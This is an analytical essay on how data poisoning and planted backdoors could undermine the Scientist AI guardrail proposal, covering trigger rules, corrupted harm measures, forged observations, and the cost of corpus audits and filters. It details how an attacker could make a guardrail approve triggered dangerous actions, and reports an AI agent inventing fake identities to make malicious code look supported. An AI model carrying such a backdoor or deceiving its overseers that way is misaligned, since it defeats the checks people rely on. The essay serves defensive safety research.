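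With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens, so even if only a tiny fraction of them make sense, there are a huge number of such queries. The weights in an average must add up to one, so almost every query gets an extremely small weight, and uniqueness guarantees only that no weight is zero.

The poisoning experiments are still relevant despite these differences. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a Scientist AI would use the same raw data and network architectures as current models, and that its training would be much closer to ordinary pretraining than to reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Scientist AI predictor would retain the information needed for next-token prediction. One could get a token's probability by asking the predictor how likely the text is to have any continuation that begins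 with that token.

A predictor that met this standard would correctly learn that gibberish follows the trigger in the poisoned documents. This would do harm only if it affected the predictor's answers about the world.

Outside assessments of the Scientist AI proposal have looked at other dangers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes. They marked four of the failure modes as not a problem for Scientist AI and only one, reduced performance, as a clear problem. Their list, which they say is not exhaustive, does not include data poisoning.

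One of the four is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Dung and Mai saw no particular reason to expect this in a system that has neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning. Their argument is weaker if, as Bengio says, the predictor's training closely resembles pretraining. The LessWrong post raises a similar concern, that a predictor trained on human text could again learn to play a malicious character.

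The first versions may resemble the tested models even more closely. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, but LawZero's short-term plans include fine-tuning an existing open model into a guardrail. Bengio expects this to work reasonably well, though without the guarantees. The guardrail would start from weights trained to predict the next token in web text, and could inherit any backdoor already in them.

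### When the poison changes the target

Suppose an attacker wants a guardrail to treat any request with a certain marker as harmless. Suppose also that the prior odds that the marker indicates a harmless request are one in a million, and that each planted record is twice as likely if it does, so each record doubles the odds. The odds are about even after 20 records and about a thousand to one in favour after 30. As in the counting model, the size of the corpus doesn't matter if nothing else in it is evidence about the marker.

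This example treats the planted records as independent evidence, but forged records aren't independent. A prior that accounts for possible forgery would discount them, and contextualization is meant to help with this. But if the discount is too small, the posterior itself contains the planted rule.

A perfect learner will then reproduce the rule. The objective still has exactly one minimum, but a predictor at that minimum gives the wrong answers. More computing power brings the predictor closer to those answers, so the reason for expecting Scientist AI to become safer with scale now helps the attacker.

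The predictor would also remain honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it would still approximate the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. Their proof that the target does not depend on consequences requires only that the dataset lie in the past and that certain reshufflings of future events leave the prior unchanged. A poisoned dataset also lies in the past, so the proof still applies. A guardrail could therefore be honest and disinterested and still approve every dangerous action that carries the marker.

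Poisoning the target also corrupts the measure of danger. In the formal argument, a predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) The comparison uses probabilities from the posterior because nobody has access to the true ones.

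Suppose deploying the predictor raises the true probability of the harm from 0.1% to 50% because an attacker uses the marker. The log-odds then rise by 6.9. If the poisoned posterior assigns the harm a probability of 0.1% whether or not the predictor is deployed, the measured rise is zero and the predictor passes.

The argument also requires the ideal guardrail, which uses the posterior itself, to be safe enough over a whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this. If the posterior contains the planted rule, a check that relies on the posterior would also pass.

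They assume that nobody has adversarially curated the observations, and they list a neutral prior and dataset among the four ingredients of the full safety argument. They believe it would be difficult to select data that makes deploying the posterior cause a particular effect, especially after contextualization, and that such data is very unlikely to arise by accident. They don't analyse such attacks. They also treat it as a separate question whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, which their theorems don't settle.

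They are surely right that it would be unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker would be trying to cause it. The 250-document experiments are some evidence against the claim that it would be difficult, but they attacked next-token models. Nobody has measured how hard it is to move a Bayesian posterior over contextualized statements, and it could be much harder.

The condition will also be hard to meet in practice if the raw data is the same as for current models, because a developer can choose sources in good faith and still end up with a dataset that someone else has tampered with.

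Asked by 80,000 Hours whether mistakes in the data that the predictor takes as verified fact would be a big problem, Bengio was "pretty sure that a small percentage of error" would make little difference. This is plausible for honest mistakes, which mostly err in different directions and concern subjects that other data also covers. But planted errors can all support the same false claim about a subject that nothing else in the corpus addresses, so a tiny percentage may be enough to change what the predictor learns.

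### When the poison changes only the approximation

Now suppose the target is right, so that the prior gives forgery enough weight and the posterior assigns triggered actions the same danger as any others. The real network will still never match the posterior exactly. It might learn a simple rule from the planted records and apply it to questions about the world.

Something like this happened in the agent experiments, where the models acted on rules that were only stated in the poisoned documents. A Scientist AI would have some protection that those models lacked, because its objective penalises any departure from the posterior. The amount of protection depends on the size of the penalty.

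Suppose that one training query in a million carries the trigger, and that the predictor's wrong answer to each of these costs 10 nats. That is a severe error. A predictor incurs a loss of 10 nats when it gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to something that turns out to be true. Yet the average loss rises by only

10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats.

A predictor with an average excess loss of 0.001 nats would be extremely accurate, and errors this bad on every triggered query would make up 1% of that excess.

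The same arithmetic shows how close to optimal a predictor must be for its average loss to limit its error on triggered queries. If the average excess loss is ε and a share w of the queries carry the trigger, the average excess loss on those queries can be as high as ε/w. With ε at 0.001 and w at one in a million, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to rule anything out. The last column of the table gives the overall average excess loss that would guarantee an average excess of at most 0.1 nats on triggered queries. With an excess of 0.1 nats, if the target gives a harm a 50% probability, the predictor can't give it less than about 29% on a typical triggered query.

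| Share of training queries with the trigger | Rise in average loss from 10-nat errors | Average excess loss needed to keep triggered errors below 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000001 |

The uniqueness claim implies that an excess loss of exactly zero would rule out the backdoor, however rare its trigger. But no real training run reaches zero, and an average excess loss near zero is almost no evidence of how the predictor handles a rare kind of query.

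Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a minimum total weight. This helps with harm questions in general, but it doesn't set a minimum for those with a particular trigger. If harm questions made up a tenth of training and one in a million of them had the trigger, 10-nat errors on the triggered questions would raise the average loss on harm questions by 0.00001 nats, and the overall average by a tenth of that. A developer would have to know the trigger to give those questions more weight.

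The accuracy results have the same gap. Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about confident errors, which they define with an adjustable margin. At one setting, a confident error is an answer above 95% when the target is below 90%, or below 5% when the target is above 10%. They assume that the predictor converges to the target on almost all of the queries it will receive in use, and prove from this that confident errors become vanishingly rare among the queries that arrive. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries.

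This standard is reasonable for natural oddities, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request. Queries that made up a millionth of the training weight could then make up all of the traffic during an attack. Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial queries from the scope of their argument.

Confidence estimates are another possible safeguard. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI would estimate how far to trust each of its answers, so that the system could reject questions when its confidence was low, although the formal guarantees don't depend on this. These estimates might catch some backdoors. But the network would learn to make them from the same training data, and if a rule held in every planted record, the network could assign high confidence to answers that followed it.

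### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues know that training won't reach the optimum. They note that safety in the limit already follows if the predictor converges and the ideal guardrail is safe enough. In their main theorem, which is about predictors still some way from the optimum, they aim to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one at any step.

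The argument sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Within each band, some fraction of predictors would be dangerous if one drew them at random in the way that training initialises a network. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. Training doesn't draw at random, so it may make dangerous predictors more common within a band than they were at the start. C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so, over all bands and all training steps. The theorem is

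probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up the bands. Suppose that 70% of training runs end in a band where one random predictor in a billion is dangerous, and 30% in a band where one in 100 million is. If training multiplies these fractions by at most 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

0.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷.

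The theorem gives a slightly looser limit, because it applies the worst fraction to every band: 100 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a million.

The proof is uncontroversial, and the only difficulty is showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and they offer structural arguments instead.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes coordination, and that few of the possible patterns of error would support the same harmful plan. The theorem covers only harms that would require many wrong answers or very large errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues similarly that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors, so a dangerous one is unlikely to appear by accident.

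They argue that C_bad should be small because the objective never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers. Training therefore does not directly select for the dangerous predictors in a band. It could still favour them, but only if some property available to the training algorithm, such as gradient size, happened to correlate with where they were.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the resulting protection covers anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only through incredible luck. Such a network can hardly do anything, so this would be a very strong guarantee.

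### Ten thousand errors or one rule

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Scientist AI acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe psychological damage to a group of users who were healthy when they started. To cause it, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve a long series of manipulative replies to each person. With 100 users and 100 critical replies per user, that makes 10,000 wrong approvals. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all of them is

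0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The errors would not be independent if every manipulative reply contained the same trigger. A predictor could then make all 10,000 errors by following one rule, which is to give a low estimate of harm whenever the trigger is present. Suppose, for illustration, that one random predictor in 10^15 followed this rule, which matches the odds of guessing a three-token trigger. The dangerous fraction would then be at least 10^−15, which is tiny but 10^19,985 times the estimate that assumes independent errors.

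Networks can learn general rules of this kind. The agent backdoor, for example, extended to new file paths. Requiring many errors makes an accidental failure less likely, but it hardly hinders an attacker who can teach the network one rule that covers them all.

Bengio and colleagues answer part of this objection well by presenting the 1% as merely illustrative and stating that the theorem "does not assume independence". R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern of errors, whatever causes the errors to occur together. If a shared rule makes the pattern more common among random predictors, R_shell is larger and the bound is looser, as it should be. The objection therefore shows that the figure of 10^−20,000 is not a reliable guide to triggered failures, but it does not refute the theorem.

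An appendix to their paper also says that dangerous predictors might not be so rare if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions along which the loss barely changes. Errors on a rare trigger fit that description, since in the one-in-a-million example even severe errors changed the average loss by only 0.00001 nats. A predictor with the backdoor and one without it could easily fall into the same loss band. A low loss therefore does little to rule out a backdoor, though this doesn't make backdoors common among random predictors, which would still need to contain the rule.

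Their other reply is that C_bad is meant to account for training that makes dangerous predictors more common, so it is large if planted documents teach the rule. This is also correct, but it undermines their reason for expecting C_bad to be small, which is that training would need accidental information about where the dangerous predictors are. A poisoner supplies that information on purpose. The training process can follow every rule against rewarding consequences and still produce a dangerous predictor just by fitting the data, because the attacker has already worked out the desired consequence and written documents that lead to it.

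A randomly initialised network has essentially no chance of containing a backdoor for one particular string. After training with 250 poisoned documents, all the next-token models that Souly and colleagues tested had one. If a Scientist AI picked up a dangerous backdoor as reliably, the probability on the left of the inequality would be close to 1, so C_bad × R_shell would have to be at least about 1. The theorem would still be true, but a bound that high puts essentially no limit on a probability.

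The theorem also doesn't require agency, which a backdoor lacks. It covers any pattern of errors that leads to the specified harm, whether or not the predictor has a goal. The argument in Bengio's talk covers only agentic predictors.

Finally, Bengio and colleagues can answer that a poisoned dataset breaks the conditions they set, which is their most complete reply. The theorem still holds, because it follows from its definitions whatever the data contain, but if the corpus may be poisoned, it no longer supports the conclusion that the predictor is safe. If the poison has changed the target, the bound limits the chance of a predictor that is dangerous according to a corrupted measure. If the poison has distorted only the approximation, the measure is sound, but the argument for a small C_bad no longer holds.

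Whether a real Scientist AI would learn a planted rule is still an open question, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could start to answer it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one way to demonstrate the approach is to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on the new objective. Researchers could train some of these models with planted records and some without, match them by loss, and compare their estimates of harm when the trigger is present. Bengio and colleagues already suggest trying to falsify their claims that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them within narrow loss bands. If the planted rule made a predictor dangerous, the share of poisoned runs that learned it would set a lower bound on C_bad × R_shell, two numbers that have so far been supported only by argument.

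## Whether recording text as attributed claims removes the poison

The models in the poisoning experiments trained on raw text, where a planted sentence looks like any other sentence. A Scientist AI would train only on contextualized text, in which nearly every source becomes a record of who said what. If this works as intended, 250 planted documents would be evidence only that somebody published them.

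### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues require every record in the training data to be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that was actually run, or a proven statement. A communication act is the event of a named agent saying or writing something, with metadata giving the source, venue and time. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual observation is treated as a communication act by default, which would include nearly all of the web.

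Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states on a particular date that its product is safe. The predictor would learn from this in four steps:

1. The pipeline records that the company made the statement on that date. It does not record that the product is safe.
2. During training, a companion network called the Explainer proposes further statements that might account for the record, perhaps that the company is losing sales. It must always include the claim itself, "the product is safe", as a hidden variable whose value no record supplies.
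3. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts them to fit the rest of the data.
4. When somebody later asks whether the product is safe, the question uses the same words as the hidden variable. The predictor answers with the probability it has learned for that variable, and does not imitate the company.

Text that makes no claim is recorded the same way, so a greeting becomes the fact that somebody gave a greeting. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies this to a common attack on chatbots, in which an attacker uses hostile text to tell the system to ignore its earlier instructions. A Scientist AI would treat that text as just another thing somebody wrote.

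The metadata should let the predictor give more weight to reliable sources. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor would learn that the society published this, but would give the claim itself a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

These are requirements, and Bengio and colleagues don't yet have an algorithm that meets them. They expect such an algorithm to have "partial robustness" to poisoning, because it would weigh the truth of a planted claim against other explanations of why somebody made it. They don't rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution, or attacks on the contextualizer, the software that rewrites the text.

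### Gibberish after a trigger

Contextualization should work well against the attack in the main pretraining experiments. The predictor would train on records stating that 250 pages contained a certain string followed by nonsense. With an ideal posterior, it would learn that pages with this string tend to continue with nonsense, which is true and harmless. Gibberish contains no claim, so there is no hidden variable for the attacker to influence. The predictor also outputs a probability instead of text, so it cannot produce gibberish.

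The nearest equivalent would be a meaningless probability whenever the trigger appears in a query. The planted records don't teach this directly, because they pair the trigger with strange text, not with strange answers to factual questions. But a network that has learned to react strongly to the trigger may react in ways the attacker never planned. When Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make their models comply with harmful requests, the trigger often just made the models incoherent.

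The Explainer is more exposed than the predictor because it writes text. A trigger could make it propose irrelevant statements, and an answer that averages over those statements would miss what mattered. The damage would be limited, since the predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probabilities. The predictor can also answer directly, so a large gap between its answers with and without the Explainer would be a useful warning sign.

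### When 250 sources agree

Suppose 250 websites, each under a different name, make the same false claim. The probability the predictor should assign to the claim depends almost entirely on whether the sources are independent.

Suppose the claim starts with odds of one to a million. A source that discusses the question affirms the claim 99% of the time if it is true and 49.5% of the time if it is false, so one report affirming it doubles the odds. If 250 such reports come from independent sources, they multiply the odds by 2²⁵⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵, and the claim becomes practically certain. If one person wrote all 250, the first report still doubles the odds to two to a million, but the other 249 add nothing because they were bound to agree with it.

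A real predictor wouldn't know which of these is the case. Let c be the probability, before considering what the pages claim, that they have a common author. The reports then multiply the odds by

[(1 − c) × 0.99²⁵⁰ + c × 0.99] / [(1 − c) × 0.495²⁵⁰ + c × 0.495].

| Initial probability of a common author | Factor by which 250 reports multiply the odds | Independent reports with the same effect | Final probability of the claim |
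|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ | 250 | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 164,000 | about 17 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 166 | about 7 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 | about 2 | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0002% |

Even a slight suspicion that one author wrote all the reports removes most of the evidence they provide. If the claim is false, 250 independent sources would almost never all affirm it, but one author could easily publish 250 documents that do, so the agreement is evidence of a common author. Publishing more pages can even weaken the evidence for the claim. With an initial suspicion of 1 in 1,000, a thousand unanimous reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 2.1, because a thousand independent sources would rarely be unanimous even about something true. If the common author would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the reports provide no evidence for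 it.

An ideal posterior should therefore cope with this attack, provided that its prior gives enough probability to the poisoned documents having a common author. Bengio and colleagues require the prior to give every possible causal model some probability, so it can't rule out a common author, but it could still give that possibility too little probability.

This is harder for a trained network, because it must infer from the records that the sources are connected, and the attacker writes much of the metadata. False identities are also easy to create. Lu and Bengio describe an AI agent that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, invented several online identities to make its malicious code appear to have independent support.

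The proposal also relies on a claim's truth being a simple explanation for many reports at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that this should make networks learn facts about the world instead of treating each report separately. A common author would explain the 250 planted pages just as simply, but the network would have to learn that explanation even though the metadata suggested otherwise.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to discount falsehoods that agree with each other, as Krestnikov found with consistent errors in mathematical solutions. Those solutions had no source labels, so the result is only a baseline for judging whether contextualization helps.

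### A label that marks actions as harmless

The most dangerous poison for a guardrail would be a set of documents stating that actions with a certain label are harmless. Contextualization turns each document into a record that some author made this claim, but it also makes the claim itself a hidden variable to which the predictor must assign a probability.

In the guardrail's favour, it would need to be very sure of the rule before it let a dangerous action through. It blocks an output when the predicted log-odds of harm are higher by a set threshold than they would be if it withheld the output. Suppose the same rule applies to an agent's actions, with a threshold of 1. An action has a 30% chance of causing harm, and the chance is 0.1% if the guardrail blocks it. If r is the probability that the label really does reduce the risk to 0.1%, the predicted chance of harm for a labelled action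 is

0.3 × (1 − r) + 0.001 × r.

When r is 50%, the predicted chance is 15% and the log-odds are 5.2 higher than with blocking. When r is 99%, the predicted chance is 0.4% and the log-odds are still 1.4 higher. The guardrail approves the action only if r exceeds about 99.4%.

If the rule starts at odds of one to a million and each record independently doubles them, 28 records are enough to reach that level. But if we initially give a 1 in 1,000 chance that the documents have a common author, then under the assumptions of the last example, 250 of them would raise the rule's odds to only 166 to a million. With an ideal posterior, the action would still be blocked. That posterior should also reflect plenty of evidence that harm depends on what an action does, and that anyone can attach a label.

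The same caution makes false alarms easy to cause. If the planted documents state that a label marks dangerous actions, the guardrail will block a harmless labelled action once it gives that rule a probability of about 0.6%. This failure is less serious, but operators might raise the threshold if the guardrail keeps blocking ordinary work.

A trained network might assign the rule a much higher probability than the posterior warrants. The recorded claim and the hidden variable are expressed in the same words, and Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn one shared representation for both. Without it, the predictor couldn't answer factual questions about subjects it knows only from people's claims. But the shared representation also means that a planted claim could influence the predictor's answers. In the agent experiments, models followed rules that the poison had only described,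 and nobody knows whether putting "this author wrote that" in front of the rule would have stopped them.

No record directly corrects a wrong probability for a hidden variable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines the related problem of how to train AI agents to report their beliefs honestly when developers can't observe those beliefs. Developers can reward true answers about things they can check, but an agent trained this way may still behave dishonestly outside the training distribution. A Scientist AI isn't an agent and would train on a different objective, but good answers about measurements and proofs still don't guarantee good answers about claims nobody can check.

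Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved this problem. They expect most faulty reasoning to show up in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could read it, or to violate the consistency that the objective rewards. Both safeguards can miss a planted rule, because an answer given without the Explainer leaves no statements to read, and mistakes on a rare label add almost nothing to the average loss.

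### A forged measurement or proof

Everything so far assumes that the pipeline records the poison as a claim somebody made. If a forged measurement is recorded as a factual observation instead, the protection disappears, because the posterior treats recorded observations as true. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that only true things are observed, and rely on contextualization to ensure it.

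Suppose the prior odds that a measurement would show a particular result are one to a million. If the pipeline records the result as a laboratory's claim, and the laboratory would falsely report such a result once in a thousand times, the odds rise a thousandfold and the probability reaches 0.1%. Recording it as an observation instead makes the probability 100%. A single forged record is enough to do this, and no amount of contrary testimony can lower the probability. The posterior would instead favor other explanations for that testimony, such as honest sources being unreliable.

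This is the only kind of poison to which an ideal posterior may be more vulnerable than a real network. Training on one false record among billions may barely change a network. In the earlier experiments on false facts, a single document seldom led Qwen3-8B to treat a false fact as true. With more training, the predictor should approximate the posterior more closely, so its predictions should also move closer to what the forgery claims.

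Computations and proofs are easier to protect than measurements. The pipeline could rerun a program or check a formal proof without relying on whoever supplied it. It would still have to check that the plain-language summary matches what the proof establishes, since an attacker could attach a false summary to a valid proof. Most measurements can't be repeated, so the pipeline has to rely on the instrument, the person who read it and everyone who handled the file.

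It is also unclear how strict the boundary would be. The definition covers only direct measurements, computations and proofs, but Bengio and colleagues present "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact and expect the data to include observations from medical studies. LawZero's examples of factual statements include a city's average temperature and the link between smoking and lung cancer. These examples are true, but a pipeline would normally get them from publications. Each kind of publication that the designers accept as fact gives an attacker another target.

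Recording almost everything as a claim would be safer, but would leave fewer statements treated as fact to judge the claims against. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and suggest checking for suspicious observations and having the predictor abstain more often. The checks could help, but abstaining is less useful here because a forged observation makes the posterior more certain.

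### Experiments with labelled sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a network learns to take account of source labels. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about famous people, with the names replaced by random aliases. Separate training examples, called definitions, stated which person each alias stood for. Each definition was tagged with one of two random strings. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the other marked definitions that did not.

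In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. When the researchers then asked it about the new aliases, it did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag, although only the tag distinguished the two groups in that stage. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

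So ordinary next-token training can teach a network to give some sources more weight. However, the model absorbed some of the false definitions from the first stage, even though they slightly worsened its answers. This suggests that a label showing a source to be unreliable reduces the influence of its claims but doesn't eliminate it.

The researchers also ran versions in which the reliable tag sometimes marked false definitions and the unreliable tag sometimes marked true ones. When the tags were still mostly dependable, false definitions with the reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the unreliable one. An attacker would therefore do best to plant text in a trusted source. The Wikipedia attack that Carlini and colleagues described would do this, because the poisoned snapshot would carry Wikipedia's name.

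When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag, the equivalent of a source with no history, than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two training stages. If the first result held up, it would be a serious weakness in a predictor, because an attacker can easily invent new sources.

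These experiments had no attacker, and the model learned to predict text instead of estimating whether statements are true, so they are evidence about what networks do with source labels but not a test of contextualization. LawZero doesn't list such a test among its research. The experiment it presents tests whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the first use will be as a guardrail.

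Bengio and colleagues propose tests that researchers could adapt. One compares the predictor's answers to pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's claim. Others check whether answers stay the same when the query is paraphrased or translated. If researchers planted claims in the training data, the first test would directly measure the leak from claims to facts. A predictor that works properly should become confident that sources made the claim, but raise its probability for the claim itself only as far as the evidence justifies. Researchers could then vary the number of planted documents and the number of apparent authors separately to see which affects the predictor's answers.

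### Starting from a pretrained model

The Scientist AI design rules out starting from a pretrained language model, although LawZero may build its early guardrails from one. Bengio and colleagues also think experiments that fine-tune an existing model on contextualized data would give useful evidence of how the approach compares with ordinary training.

Besides backdoors, a predictor built this way could inherit false claims that the original model absorbed without any record of who made them. Contextualized training might correct many of these claims, because other records would contradict them. It would probably do little to a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the new data, just as clean training did little to the agent backdoors.

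The argument that dangerous predictors are rare would also rest on a false premise, because it assumes random initial parameters. If training begins from a single poisoned model, every run starts with the backdoor already in place.

A test of planted falsehoods on a fine-tuned model would therefore need a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned the same way but without the planted records. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether an error came from the planted records or from the original model. A backdoor in the original model would affect both copies, so comparing them would not reveal it.

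Training the predictor from scratch may not fully solve the problem, because something still has to sort trillions of tokens into claims and observations. Bengio and colleagues call this process automated but don't say what would carry it out. An existing language model is the obvious candidate, and it could have a backdoor. If a trigger made it label a web page as a direct measurement, the attacker would need only one page to make the posterior assign probability 1 to a falsehood.

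## How many poisoned documents an audit would have to rule out

The safety argument for Scientist AI assumes that nobody has adversarially curated the data, and a developer would have to audit the corpus to check this. In the main pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents always planted the backdoor and 100 never did, so an audit might only need to show that fewer than about 100 remain.

This example uses two corpora, each averaging 1,000 tokens per document. The smaller has 260 million documents, which matches the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues trained on. The larger has 15 billion documents, or 15 trillion tokens, somewhat more than SmolLM3's corpus. The limit of 100 poisoned documents is an extrapolation for the larger corpus.

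### Reading a random sample

Suppose an auditor reads documents chosen at random and recognises every poisoned one. If the sample covers a share f of the corpus, the chance of missing all 250 poisoned documents is

(1 − f)^250,

which falls to 5% when f is about 1.2%. A sample of that size contains three poisoned documents on average.

Finding one poisoned document would show that somebody had attacked the corpus, and the auditor could then search for others like it. A sample with none is weaker evidence, because it only limits how large the poisoned share could be. By the same rule as for tests of a model's behaviour, a clean sample of s documents shows with 95% confidence that this share is below about 3/s. To show that the corpus contains fewer than 100 poisoned documents, the auditor would have to sample about 3% of it.

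| Aim, at 95% confidence | Share of the corpus to read | Documents to read out of 260 million | Documents to read out of 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find at least one of 250 poisoned documents | 1.2% | 3.1 million | about 180 million |
| Show that fewer than 100 remain | 3% | 7.8 million | 450 million |
| Show that fewer than 20 remain | 14% | 36 million | 2.1 billion |
| Show that none remain | 95% | 247 million | 14.25 billion |

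The auditor's work grows in proportion to the corpus, but the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely grows. A document of a thousand tokens is about 750 words and takes about three minutes to read. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 195 years to read 7.8 million such documents and over 11,000 years to read 450 million.

These figures also assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document they read. A reader who recognises only half of them has to read twice as many documents. A reader who recognises one in a hundred could read the entire corpus and still have an 8% chance of missing all 250.

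Language models read much faster than people. Processing a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so a model with a tenth as many parameters as the one being trained could read the whole corpus using about 3% of the training compute. Sampling would then be unnecessary, and the audit's success would depend on how well the model recognises poison.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Three human annotators agreed with one another on which documents were defective at 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57.

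### Removing poison with a filter

A filter can miss some poisoned documents and still stop the attack. If training can safely include 100 of them and the attacker plants k, the filter's recall (the share of poisoned documents it catches) has to be at least 1 − 100/k. That is 60% for 250 planted documents, 90% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. At these recalls, the filter misses 100 poisoned documents on average, so a cautious developer would want slightly higher recall, such as 65% for 250 documents.

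*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need near-perfect recall because so few poisoned documents can be enough. That is right if the attacker can plant 10,000 documents, but too pessimistic if the attacker can plant only a few hundred. It may also be too pessimistic for the paper's own command backdoor. With about 500,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, one 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. With 50,000, the figure was 0.8%. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents might therefore have removed most of the effect, although each figure comes from a single run.

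Filters also remove clean documents. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a filter would discard about 15 million of the 15 billion documents. This would barely affect the model's performance. In the Chinchilla formula, with an exponent of 0.35, removing 0.1% of the text raises the data-dependent part of the loss by about 0.035%. A developer can therefore discard a flagged document without knowing whether it is malicious. The false alarms would matter more if they fell mostly on one language or subject.

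Reviewing the same 15 million documents by hand, however, would take about 375 working years at three minutes each. Even if the filter had caught all 250 poisoned documents, reviewers would read 60,000 harmless ones for each poisoned one, and people who almost never see a real case tend to miss it. So a developer could filter the corpus without ever finding out whether anyone had attacked it.

### Why 100 may be the wrong limit

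The limit of 100 comes from one behaviour and one trigger, and other settings gave very different numbers. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo when it was fine-tuned at a high learning rate. If pretraining were that sensitive, an auditor would have to read 14% of the corpus instead of 3%. But 2,500 documents barely planted the command backdoor, so a limit of 100 would be stricter than necessary for that attack.

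An attacker can also plant several triggers at once, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with two. A limit on the total number of poisoned documents also limits each trigger, because if fewer than 100 remain in total, no trigger can have 100 or more. But an auditor who finds one backdoor learns little about the others. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one document for each of ten triggers with 250 documents apiece, the auditor would have to read 2.1% of the corpus, or about 310 million of 15 billion documents.

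If several triggers lead to the same behaviour, each might also need fewer than 100 documents of its own, because the documents for all of them could teach the model that behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted only one trigger per model in their pretraining runs, so their results can't show whether this happens.

A single limit on the number of poisoned documents makes less sense for false claims that need no trigger, because their effect depends on how much clean text covers the same subject.

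### What real filters catch

Public pipelines for turning web crawls into training corpora remove most of their input, but they are designed to remove junk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through four of them. The output mostly reads like software manuals, so they compared it with real technical documentation of similar length.

| Pipeline and type of document | Poison Fountain output that survived | Comparable real material that survived | Documents an attacker would submit for 100 to survive |
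|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, code | 93.6% | 95.0% | about 107 |
| C4, text | 50.8% | 55.3% | about 200 |
| FineWeb, text | 13.0% | 0.3% | about 770 |
| DCLM-baseline, text | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 100,000 |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all of the poisoned text, but it also removed nearly all of the real documentation. FineWeb's pipeline kept the poisoned text over 40 times as often as the real documentation. Most of the text that the pipelines removed failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter and so penalises pages full of numbers and symbols, whether or not they contain errors. Among the code documents that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

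That study didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its results show that the filters ignore errors but don't show that the errors would do any damage. The study also tested three published poisoning attacks that do work on models. The poisoned documents' survival rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those of their clean originals, and were sometimes higher.

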